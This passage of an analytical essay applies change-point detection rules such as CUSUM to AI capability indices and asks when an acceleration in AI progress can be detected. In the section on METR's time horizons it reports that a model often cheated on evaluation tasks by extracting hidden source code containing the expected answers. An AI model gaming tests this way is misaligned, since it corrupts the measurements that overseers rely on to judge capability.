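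Some evidence comes from economic data, which resemble an AI index more than measurements of factory parts do. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko report that the economist Ergashev applied CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts to the OECD's monthly leading indicators to catch turning points in the US business cycle. Shiryaev-Roberts was quicker at the same risk of false alarms. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko's own trial on stock prices also slightly favoured it. Shiryaev-Roberts is a sensible choice for an official whose alarm leads to a closer look at most, and who can reset the rule and carry on. If one false alarm could discredit the whole monitoring effort, CUSUM's protection against the worst case seems worth more. Shiryaev-Roberts is also related to rules that start from probabilities, because it is the limit of Shiryaev's rule for a known prior as the chance of a change in any one quarter approaches zero.

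### When the size of the change is unknown

So far the official has known that the pace would double, but a real acceleration could be smaller or larger. The next table gives detection delays, in quarters, for three versions of CUSUM, all set for one false alarm in 20 years but each using a different guess about the new pace.

| CUSUM designed for | Pace rises by half | Pace doubles | Pace triples |
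|---|---|---|---|
| A rise by half | 10.4 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| A doubling | 11.4 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| A tripling | 15.7 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

A wrong guess about the size of the change usually slows detection only modestly. The delay for the version designed for a doubling is within about a quarter of the best version's in every column. A more serious problem is that a rise by half takes at least two and a half years to detect with any version, because each reading carries so little information about it. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko warn that ignoring uncertainty about the size altogether can severely slow the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, so it is worth checking several possible sizes before choosing a design.

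A standard way to avoid guessing the size of the rise is to run all three versions side by side and act on whichever raises the alarm first. To keep the overall rate to one false alarm in 20 years, it is enough to set each version for one in 60 years, which adds at most about 1.4 quarters to the delay of the version designed for a doubling. Another method, the generalised likelihood ratio, takes each possible starting date, finds the new pace that best fits the readings since then, and uses that pace in the sum. It can catch a rise of any size, but it needs a higher threshold because the best-fitting pace always fits the readings somewhat better than the true one.

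Uncertainty about the old pace is a more serious problem, because it can make the actual false-alarm rate very different from the calculated one. Suppose the official estimates the old pace at 3.75 points from three years of quarterly gains. The estimate has a standard error of 3/√12, or 0.87 points. An error of 0.75 points, less than one standard error, changes the mean time to false alarm from 20 years to 8 if the true pace is 4.5, or to nearly 60 if it is 3. Underestimating the noise also makes false alarms more frequent. If the true standard deviation is 4 instead of 3, the official gets one about every 6 years.

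When the old distribution is uncertain, Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, suggests fixing the tolerable delay and making false alarms as rare as possible, rather than fixing the false-alarm rate and minimising delay. This suits a government, which may know how soon it must act better than it knows how the index normally behaves. In the standard example, limiting the average delay to three quarters allows a mean time to false alarm of a little over seven years. If that is too short, the official knows at once that the index is not good enough for the purpose.

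### When the readings are correlated

CUSUM treats each gain as independent evidence, which is a mistake if one high gain makes the next more likely to be high. For example, several developers might release models in the same half-year, or a popular training method might happen to suit the benchmarks. Random runs of high gains then last longer, and W reaches the threshold too often. If gains in successive quarters have a correlation of 0.3, the rule that should give a false alarm once every 20 years would give one in well under ten years on average.

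Errors in the level of the index have the opposite effect, because they push successive gains in opposite directions and so partly cancel. False alarms are then much rarer than the official intended, so the official could safely use a lower threshold.

The usual remedy is to compare each reading with the value predicted from earlier readings and use the log-likelihood ratio of the difference. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe results for dependent readings that give a lower limit on the detection delay and a procedure that reaches it when false alarms are rare. The correction brings the false-alarm rate back under control, but correlated readings still carry less information. At a correlation of 0.3, the long-run information per reading falls from 0.78 to 0.42, and a doubling takes about six quarters to detect instead of four.

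All of this requires a model of the correlation, and a few years of quarterly data won't support a very detailed one. In *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, Cooper and Meyn (2026) keep Page's recursion but replace the log-likelihood ratio with the best function from a simpler class, arguing that using the exact ratio requires too much statistical knowledge. They also derive approximate thresholds for such rules, which proved accurate in their numerical experiments. An official could take a similar but cruder approach by simulating thousands of ordinary histories with plausible correlations and raising the threshold until false alarms are rare enough in all of them.

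### When the change is gradual

The pace of AI progress may double gradually. Suppose it climbs in equal steps from 3.75 to 7.5 points a quarter over two years. In each of the first three quarters, the average gain is below the midpoint of 5.625, so the readings on average count as evidence against a doubling. CUSUM with the 20-year threshold takes nearly eight quarters from the start of the climb to raise the alarm, almost twice as long as for a sudden doubling. By then the pace has usually risen most of the way to 7.5.

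The standard remedy is to build the expected path into the rule. For each possible starting date, the official compares the readings with a rising pace instead of one that has already doubled. Xie and colleagues mention power grids, where the readings pass through several transient phases after a line fails, and engineers model each phase in turn. This works well when the path is known from physics. Nobody knows the path of an AI acceleration, so the official would need a few candidate paths, and each one added raises the threshold slightly. Designing CUSUM for a smaller rise is simpler, but it saves little time here, because the early quarters of a slow climb hardly differ from ordinary ones.

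A gradual change also makes it less clear what counts as a false alarm. Cooper and Meyn give the example of a car engine that becomes noisy, then loses power and seizes up an hour later. If the change point is the moment the engine seizes, a warning ten minutes earlier is a false alarm by the usual definition, even though the driver would be grateful for it. So they replace the probability of a false alarm with the average time by which the alarm comes too early, and weigh that against the average delay. For a pace that climbs over two years, an alarm one quarter before the doubling is complete would be a small error, and one five years before it would be a large one.

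## The 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index is a real case on which to test these rules. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI announced this in December 2025, about 20 months after the pace changed. An official running CUSUM might have raised the alarm a year earlier, or might still have been waiting in the summer of 2026, depending on how noisy they thought the index was.

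### How Epoch AI builds the index

The index uses Ho and colleagues' S-shaped curve, which gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model at 140 on the index should score about 25% and a model at 150 about 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%. A steep benchmark separates models well only near its own difficulty, so the index needs benchmarks at many levels of difficulty. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59, with scores for 264 models.

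Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores, without release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute switched in November 2026 to a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives each model a range of plausible capabilities. The calculations below use a table from before that change.

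The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Both models set records, so the record rose by 20 points in less than 14 months by definition. The data determine only how progress in other periods compares with progress in this one. The claim that the pace nearly doubled in 2024 therefore depends largely on how small the earlier gains were.

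The choice of benchmarks also affects the trend. When Ho and colleagues refitted their model to 100 random selections of benchmarks, the estimated yearly gain at the frontier mostly fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units on their capability scale, compared with a main estimate of 0.55. Models did slightly better on benchmarks whose results AI companies publish than on others, by 0.12 units or roughly 3 points on Epoch AI's scale, though this difference could have been due to chance. If companies tuned their models more heavily to the published benchmarks each year, however, the index could show an acceleration that had not happened.

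### An experiment with invented accelerations

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method detects an acceleration. In a typical simulation, 600 models appear over ten years, and their capabilities rise along a straight line that becomes steeper at a chosen date. The difficulty of 30 benchmarks rises at a constant rate throughout. The researchers test each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and keep only scores between 5% and 95%. They estimate the models' capabilities from those scores and fit two straight segments to the frontier models, placing the break where the fit is best. They count an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeds a threshold.

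With moderate noise, the method usually detected a twofold acceleration that affected all models within 2 to 3 months. Raising the noise eightfold, from its lowest level to its highest, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The main problem was false positives. In simulations with no acceleration, the method found one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If false alarms come at a constant rate, a 38% chance of one over five years implies a mean time to false alarm of about ten years, and the same chance over one year implies about two. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation and combining it with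 other evidence.

The high false-positive rate helps explain why detection took only 2 to 3 months, compared with about a year for CUSUM in the standard example. Another reason is that the simulation supplies about 15 models a quarter, while the official gets one reading. If false alarms stayed equally rare, then under the first-order law an eightfold increase in noise would multiply the delay by about 64. In the experiment, it multiplied the delay by only 4.1. A fixed threshold for the ratio of slopes doesn't become stricter as noise increases, so some of the quick detections were probably luck.

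### The break in April 2024

On real data, Ho and colleagues' method placed the break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, a ratio of 1.95. This fell just short of their threshold of 2, so the method formally detected no acceleration. But the difference between 1.95 and 2 has no practical meaning. Estimates of a true doubling should scatter around 2, so about half would miss the threshold however much data the researchers had.

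Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a later estimate based on 17 record scores from December 2021 to November 2025. Epoch tried 5,000 possible break dates and fitted two straight lines meeting at each one. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with gains of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. Repeating the analysis on resampled data gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Two lines beat a single line in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalises extra parameters. Some acceleration looks fairly well established, but its size and date are much less certain.

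The estimated date may also be slightly early because Epoch AI's data dated Gemini 1.5 Pro's record score of 132.3 to May 2024. A later Epoch AI table, with scores as of September 2026, gives the model's May version 127.2 and its September version 132.7. Requiring the two lines to meet could also move the date earlier, because joined lines can't reproduce a sudden jump in autumn 2024 and may fit it best with an earlier bend.

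Epoch AI's data include a model released on 17 December 2025, and Aigazine's *AI capability scores jump 89% faster since April 2024* was reporting the estimate by 25 December, so the announcement came about 20 months after the April 2024 break. This gap isn't a statistical detection delay, because nobody was applying a stopping rule to the index and part of the time was spent building the index. In March 2025, METR's researchers had already suggested that time horizons began doubling faster in 2024, every four months instead of every seven.

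### CUSUM on the record scores

Suppose the official had been testing for a rise from 2 to 4 points a quarter, roughly Epoch AI's rates before and after the break. The midpoint between the two paces is 3, so CUSUM's running total adds each quarter's gain in the record score minus 3. For a mean time to false alarm of 20 years, Siegmund's approximation gives a threshold of 5.3 points if the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, and 10.4 if it is 3. The September 2026 table gives this run:

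| Quarter | Record at the end of the quarter | Gain | Gain minus 3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second to fourth | GPT-4, 126.19 | 0 each | −3.00 each | 0 |
| 2024, first | Claude 3 Opus, 126.51 | 0.32 | −2.68 | 0 |
| 2024, second | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.00 | 3.49 | +0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2024, third | o1-mini, 136.64 | 6.64 | +3.64 | 4.13 |
| 2024, fourth | o1, 142.67 | 6.03 | +3.03 | 7.16 |
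| 2025, first | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.63 | 1.96 | −1.04 | 6.12 |
| 2025, second | o3-pro, 147.51 | 2.88 | −0.12 | 6.00 |
| 2025, third | GPT-5, 150.00 | 2.49 | −0.51 | 5.49 |
| 2025, fourth | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.07 | 5.07 | +2.07 | 7.56 |
| 2026, first | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.55 | 3.48 | +0.48 | 8.04 |
| 2026, second | Claude Fable 5, 162.48 | 3.93 | +0.93 | 8.97 |

If the noise is 2 points, CUSUM raises the alarm at the end of December 2024, nine months after the start of April and a year before Epoch AI's announcement. Its total was last at zero at the end of March 2024, so it also dates the change to the second quarter of that year. The delay of three quarters is shorter than the rule's average for this change, which is about 5.6 quarters.

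If the noise is 3 points, there is no alarm by the end of June 2026. The average delay would be 9.6 quarters, so a wait of more than two years is not unusual. The table has no new record in July, but a third-quarter gain of about 4.4 points, to a record of 166.9, would trigger an alarm. By November 2026, Epoch AI ranked two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of the index, so the total may well have crossed the threshold since June.

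The same gains lead to different decisions because they are weaker evidence when the noise is higher. At the end of 2024, the gains since April were about 36 times as probable at the faster pace as at the slower one if the noise was 2 points, but only about 5 times as probable if it was 3. The December alarm requires noise of slightly less than 2.4 points.

Gains since April 2024 have had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which supports the lower figure. But an official in 2024 would have had to rely on earlier gains. In Epoch AI's older table, the record rose by 9.6, 0, 0, 0, 7.2, 0, 0, 0 and 0.8 points in the nine quarters from January 2022 to March 2024. The average is 1.95, close to the assumed 2, but the standard deviation is 3.7. With that standard deviation, the rule would have had a threshold of about 14 points and an average delay of three years, and it would not have raised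 an alarm in 2024.

If the official had assumed a noise of 2 points and started the rule in January 2022, GPT-3.5 would have triggered a false alarm at the end of March. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, a sequence of mostly zeros with occasional large jumps doesn't look much like the normally distributed noise that the calculation assumes.

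### Moving scores and uneven releases

The test also relies on hindsight. Epoch AI estimated the two paces, 2 points and 4 points, in December 2025 from data on both sides of the break, so nobody could have known in early 2024 that these were the right values to compare.

The scores also change after publication. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported Epoch AI's first scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro as 161 and 160, but by September they were 162.5 and 161.7. Scores change partly because Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that seven new ones would feed into the index. At least one round of changes did not move the 2024 alarm. On the older table, with the noise again set at 2 points, it comes in the same quarter, with a running total of 6.7.

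The latest score tends to be the least certain, but it is the one the official has to act on. In the September table, the 90% interval for o1 is less than 3 points wide, while the one for Claude Fable 5 is more than 6. Part of the error probably affects neighbouring models equally and cancels when the official subtracts one record from another, but the table doesn't show how much.

Release dates add another kind of noise. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, the lead changed 17 times and a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. Quarterly readings track such a series only coarsely. OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024, and if it had come out three weeks later, the alarm would have moved to the end of March 2025. Monthly readings would reduce such delays, but many of them would be zero and would need a separate model.

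### A jump as well as a faster pace

The two quarters in which the first reasoning models appeared account for 6.7 of the 7.2 points in the total at the end of 2024. An official who restarted the rule on 1 January 2025 would have had a total of only 3.5 points by June 2026, below both thresholds. The index has gained an average of 3.3 points a quarter since then, well above the old pace of 2 but only slightly above the midpoint of 3.

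This is consistent with another Epoch AI analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which compared how well several curves fit four measures of progress. Three of the measures, including the index, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a single jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. In the September 2026 estimate, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6.

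The 2024 change seems to combine a jump with a lasting rise in the pace of growth, and only the rise counts as acceleration. The jump triggered the alarm much sooner than the rise alone would have. An official who received the alarm in January 2025 couldn't have told the two apart without waiting to see whether growth stayed fast over the next few quarters.

### Has the pace doubled again?

The 20-year CUSUM rule for the standard example can test for a further doubling because the old pace it assumes, 3.75 points a quarter, is close to the pace since 2024. The rule raises an alarm when its running total reaches 6.6 points. The total is 1.4 at the end of 2024, falls back to zero in the first quarter of 2025 and stays there through June 2026, so even half the threshold would not have produced an alarm. An alarm in the third quarter of 2026 would have required a gain of more than 12 points that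 quarter, nearly twice the largest gain in the table above.

The six gains from January 2025 to June 2026 are about 330 times as probable at a steady 3.75 points a quarter as at 7.5, which is strong evidence against a doubling at the start of 2025. The evidence against a doubling in April 2026 is much weaker, because only one of the six gains came after that date, and it is only twice as probable at the steady pace as at the doubled one.

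The index could also miss a speed-up inside one company, because it covers models only after outsiders have tested them. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index, and its estimate was higher than Anthropic's mainly because it included newer, unreleased models.

### Finding a break afterwards

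Epoch AI used 20 months of later scores to locate the April 2024 break. At the end of June 2024, an official would have seen a gain of 3.5 points in one quarter, after four quarters with almost no gain. The running total was 0.49. The official could not have told from the data available then whether this was a new trend or an ordinary good quarter.

A retrospective analysis can also leave out breaks near the ends of the series, which are the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI considered only breaks between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates, assuming there were none near the edges. That is sensible for a historical estimate, because a line through one or two points at the end could have almost any slope. But an official watching for acceleration needs to detect recent breaks.

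The two tasks also involve different errors. The analyst tests once whether two lines fit the complete series better than one, and can choose the starting date and the method after seeing the data. The official repeats the test every quarter, so false alarms can accumulate. Epoch AI's comparison favours two lines over one by a Bayes factor of 5.7, which is moderate evidence of a past break. It does not show how often the same comparison, repeated every quarter from 2022 onwards, would have found breaks that later disappeared.

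An official could measure this by storing every version of the index as Epoch AI publishes it and running each candidate rule on the scores available at the time. Economists do something similar with official statistics that are later revised. The method can't be applied to 2024, because the versions from that period don't exist. Starting now would take little work, and after a few years it would give the official a much better estimate of the noise.

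### Fixed and moving baselines

After the 2024 acceleration, an official has to decide whether normal growth in the index is still 2 points a quarter or is now almost 4. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes testing whether each new model breaks a baseline trend, so the choice of baseline can determine whether there is an alarm.

Suppose the pace starts at 2 points a quarter and increases by 0.25 every quarter. After four years, it has tripled to 6. If an official uses the average of the previous four gains as the baseline, each new gain will be only about 0.6 points above it, even in the fourth year. To detect a doubling, the test compares each gain with the midpoint between the baseline and twice the baseline, which here is always more than 1 point above the baseline. The running total therefore keeps returning to zero, and only random noise can trigger the alarm. With a baseline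 fixed at 2 points and noise of 2 points, gains pass the midpoint after a year and the total reaches the threshold in about the eleventh quarter.

This problem matters because a real acceleration may well be gradual. Ho and colleagues mention that possibility and call for methods that look for it directly. Epoch AI compared a single break with a straight line but not with smooth exponential growth. So far, there is little sign that the index's growth has kept speeding up since the break. The record score rose by 16.5 points in 2024, by 12.4 in 2025 and at an annual rate of about 15 in the first half of 2026.

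A rule with a fixed baseline will keep producing alarms after the pace has settled at nearly twice the old level, even if nothing further changes. The official could keep the original rule as a record of how far the pace has risen since 2023 and add a rule with a new fixed baseline after each confirmed alarm. The official should change the baseline only by an explicit decision with a date and a reason, because if software refits it automatically every quarter, a government could get used to the faster pace without anyone having decided to accept it.

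### One S-curve after another

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, instead interpret the same period as part of a series of S-curves, in which each new technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. They see reasoning as the latest of these technologies, which took over as gains from larger models and more data slowed. They prove that if total capability is the product of several such curves, growth can look roughly exponential until the last curve begins to flatten. If they are right, the December 2024 alarm detected the arrival of one technology, and the pace will fall again unless another follows.

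Ge and colleagues published this in February 2026 and fitted their curves to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025, rather than to Epoch AI's index. A single S-curve through those horizons reaches its midpoint on 6 June 2025. A second model has one S-curve for basic capability, with a midpoint in November 2024, and one for reasoning, with a midpoint in June 2026. This two-curve model fits better than METR's exponential trend, with an average squared error of 204 against 340. But it has more parameters, and Ge and colleagues judged it on the same data they used to fit it. They say that the comparison isn't rigorous and that they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a firm forecast.

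Scores published since then are strong evidence against the single curve. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its midpoint value, so horizons could have doubled only once more after June 2025. One doubling is worth about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index under Ho and colleagues' conversion between capability and horizons, so the record score should have levelled off near 152. It passed 153 in November 2025 and reached 162.5 in June 2026.

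The horizons themselves lead to the same conclusion. Epoch AI used horizons of about 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August, so the curve's ceiling should be no higher than about four and a half hours. Globaia puts the longest horizon in April 2026 at roughly 17 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, but this one would have to be nearly four times too high to fit under that ceiling.

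The two-curve model is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026, so gains up to June can't distinguish between them. The September table shows no new record from 9 June to the end of July, but that is only about as long as a leading model usually stays on top. The newer models at the top of the index in November suggest that progress had not stopped, but whether it had slowed depends on how far they raised the record.

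The official can use the same method to watch for a slowdown. To detect a fall from 4 points a quarter back to 2, the official subtracts each quarter's gain from 3 and adds the result to a running total. With noise of 2 points, the alarm threshold is still 5.3. The total rose to 1.7 in September 2025, after three slow quarters, and returned to zero by the end of that year. A complete halt would add 3 points a quarter and trigger the alarm after two quarters, but a return to the old pace of 2 would take more than a year to detect on average.

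## Saturated tests, measures of automated research, and combining signals

METR's time horizons could give the official a second index to watch, but their ordinary pace is hard to determine. When METR (2026) released the current version of its task suite in January, it fitted the trend to several periods. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At the slowest rate it grows by about 40% a quarter, and at the fastest it doubles. An official who took 196 days as the baseline would conclude that the pace had more than doubled, while one who took 89 days would see nothing unusual.

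The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace. METR scored GPT-5 and a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on both its old and new task suites. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.0 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on the new one, so the same progress looks almost 50% faster on the new suite.

Even on one suite, equal steps in the time horizon may not reflect equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of about an hour, so the best models crossed most of this flat stretch during 2024. Some of the fast growth since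 then may therefore come from the time scale rather than from gains in capability.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. The other times are estimates. No task takes longer than 30 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

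Near this ceiling, small decisions by the analyst change the result. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a month of growth at the 89-day rate. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Giving the same model a perfect record on every task shorter than 15 minutes cuts its horizon to 9 hours, even though that improves its record, because the fitted curve becomes steeper.

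GPT-5.6 Sol is a more extreme case. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
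| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The lowest and highest values are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of growth at one doubling every 89 days. METR considers none of these values robust.

METR has since extended the range of its tests. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks should make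 the time horizon informative again, but the official will need older models' scores on the new tasks before comparing the pace of improvement with earlier years.

A simple model shows what a ceiling does to a detector. Suppose a suite has 40 equally hard tasks. A quarter of progress raises the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 0.4 at the old pace and 0.8 at the doubled one. The delays below come from Siegmund's approximation for one false alarm in 20 years:

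| Success rate at the start | After a quarter at the old pace | After a quarter at the doubled pace | Information per reading | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 0.72 | 4.4 quarters |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 0.32 | 7.6 quarters |
| 95% | 96.6% | 97.7% | 0.08 | 17 quarters |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 0.02 | 34 quarters |

These delays are rough, and probably too short, because they assume that the test provides the same amount of information every quarter. In practice, the test becomes less informative as the models improve.

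Ordinary results on a saturated test are also weak evidence that the pace has not changed. Suppose the official thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has already doubled. In the standard example, a year of ordinary gains would reduce that to about 1%. On the suite where models succeed 99% of the time, a year of ordinary results would reduce it only to 19%. The CUSUM total could be zero in both cases, so the official should report the information per reading alongside the total.

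The first reading above a test's ceiling can still help detect acceleration. Suppose the horizon is 6 hours and, over the next quarter, it either doubles at the old pace or quadruples at twice that pace, with measurement noise of half a doubling. A result of "at least 16 hours" then has a probability of about 20% at the old pace and 88% at the faster one, a ratio of 4.3. A quarter later, the probabilities are 88% and almost 100%, so the same result does little to distinguish the two paces.

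Something similar happened on a test suite in which models must answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. The same researchers' median forecast had been that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Progress has clearly been faster than that forecast, but the range is too wide to show by how much.

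### TasteVal's break, and the price of searching for it

Capability tests detect automated research only through its results. *TasteVal* measures how well a model chooses and interprets experiments, which is closer to the suspected cause. The model works on eight machine-learning problems and describes each experiment in words. A second model, which is the same in every run, writes and runs the code, so differences in coding ability should not affect the score. Each run has 40 hours of computing time on a single H100 chip.

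Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best attempt on each problem serves as the baseline. The compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. A multiplier of 2 means the model needed half as much. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, and Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, has 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

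This measure's doubling time fell from 14 months to 3 in December 2025. The scan that found the break computes an F-statistic at each candidate date, which measures how much better two lines fit than one, relative to the remaining scatter. The statistic peaks at 26.5 on 11 December, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

A second measure from the same runs, the performance multiplier, compares the model's final score with the expert's and ignores how much computing time either needed. Its F-statistic peaks on the same date, but only at 7.2. That would look convincing if someone had named the date in advance, because with 17 models in the fit, the standard F-distribution gives about a 0.8% chance of a value that high when there is no break.

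But the scan tried 12 dates and kept the best one. Twelve tries with a 0.8% chance each can produce a false break up to about 9% of the time. *TasteVal* therefore reran the whole scan on 3,000 artificial series with no break. About 12% of them had a peak of at least 7.2, so the performance multiplier shows no significant break. A single trend with a doubling time of 14.6 months describes it adequately. The peak of 26.5 is significant on the same test, since fewer than 1 in 1,000 artificial series reached it. CUSUM also searches over starting dates, but its threshold already allows for this because the mean time to false alarm applies to the whole procedure.

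One plausible reason for the difference is that scores rise slowly late in a run. Opus 5.5's final score is only 14% above the experts', yet the model reaches their score in less than half the time. Near the experts' level, a small improvement in quality can therefore greatly reduce computing time. The break in the compute multiplier looks real, but it comes from eight problems with clear scores and quick feedback, and the other measure does not show it. This gives officials a reason to look more closely at AI research, but not enough to justify a drastic measure.

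### What is happening inside Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a more direct measure of automation, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced this index in September 2026. The share was below 1% in February and 26% in August.

Anthropic's own models rated the work. If a newer model is more likely to classify work as led by Claude, the index rises even when nothing has changed in the laboratory. Anthropic could check for this by having old and new models rate the same sample of work. Even a real increase in work led by Claude wouldn't by itself show that progress had accelerated.

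The estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has about doubled comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked at the company from August to October and compared recent progress on well-defined tasks with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

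The interval does not account for every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR also says progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. A real acceleration at Anthropic still seems more likely than not, but the evidence for an equally large one across the industry is weaker.

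thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone who looks only at released models could describe the past year as one jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by the old rate of progress. The absence of a second doubling in the public index therefore doesn't contradict METR, whose data include unreleased models.

### Faster progress without a self-sustaining loop

Some evidence from real work points the other way. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmarks with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than implied by an extension of METR's trend or by *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses people.

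This is good evidence against those forecasts, and it supports the suspicion that tidy tests exaggerate progress. But a change detector compares the current pace of progress with the earlier pace, and progress can speed up while still falling well short of an aggressive forecast. Four months is also a short period. Staff may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved, which would hold down the measured horizon.

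*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026) studies when the feedback from AI to AI research can sustain itself. According to *TasteVal*'s summary of the model, algorithmic progress sustains itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 0.154 on a logarithmic scale, or about 17%. From reported productivity gains, Cunningham and colleagues estimate an increase of about 0.09, or 9%. At that level AI makes research faster, but each improvement leads to a smaller one and the effect fades.

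This is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI could double the pace of research without setting off further doublings. However, Cunningham and colleagues left out improvements in the choice of experiments. Since the December break, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's index, which adds up to 0.151 per point to the effective computing power for experiments.

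With this included, the loop could sustain itself in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, provided that better researchers raise output enough. The value for this effect must be at least about 0.21, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 0.15 to 0.3. If people still receive a third of research spending, the condition holds only in the upper half of that range, and it fails across the whole range once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

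Anthropic is some way from that laboratory. Infobae reports that METR was told research there advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous work. There are signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger part, so an official should keep measuring the share of research that people direct.

### Watching several series at once

The official now has several imperfect series and must decide how to combine them. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews methods for this, and the best one depends on how many series the change affects.

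If all the series should change together, the official adds their log-likelihood ratios each quarter and runs one CUSUM on the total. If they may change at different times, for instance because automation rises before capability does, the official can run a separate CUSUM on each and add the running totals. If only one or a few will change, acting on the largest running total is better, because including the unaffected series mostly adds noise.

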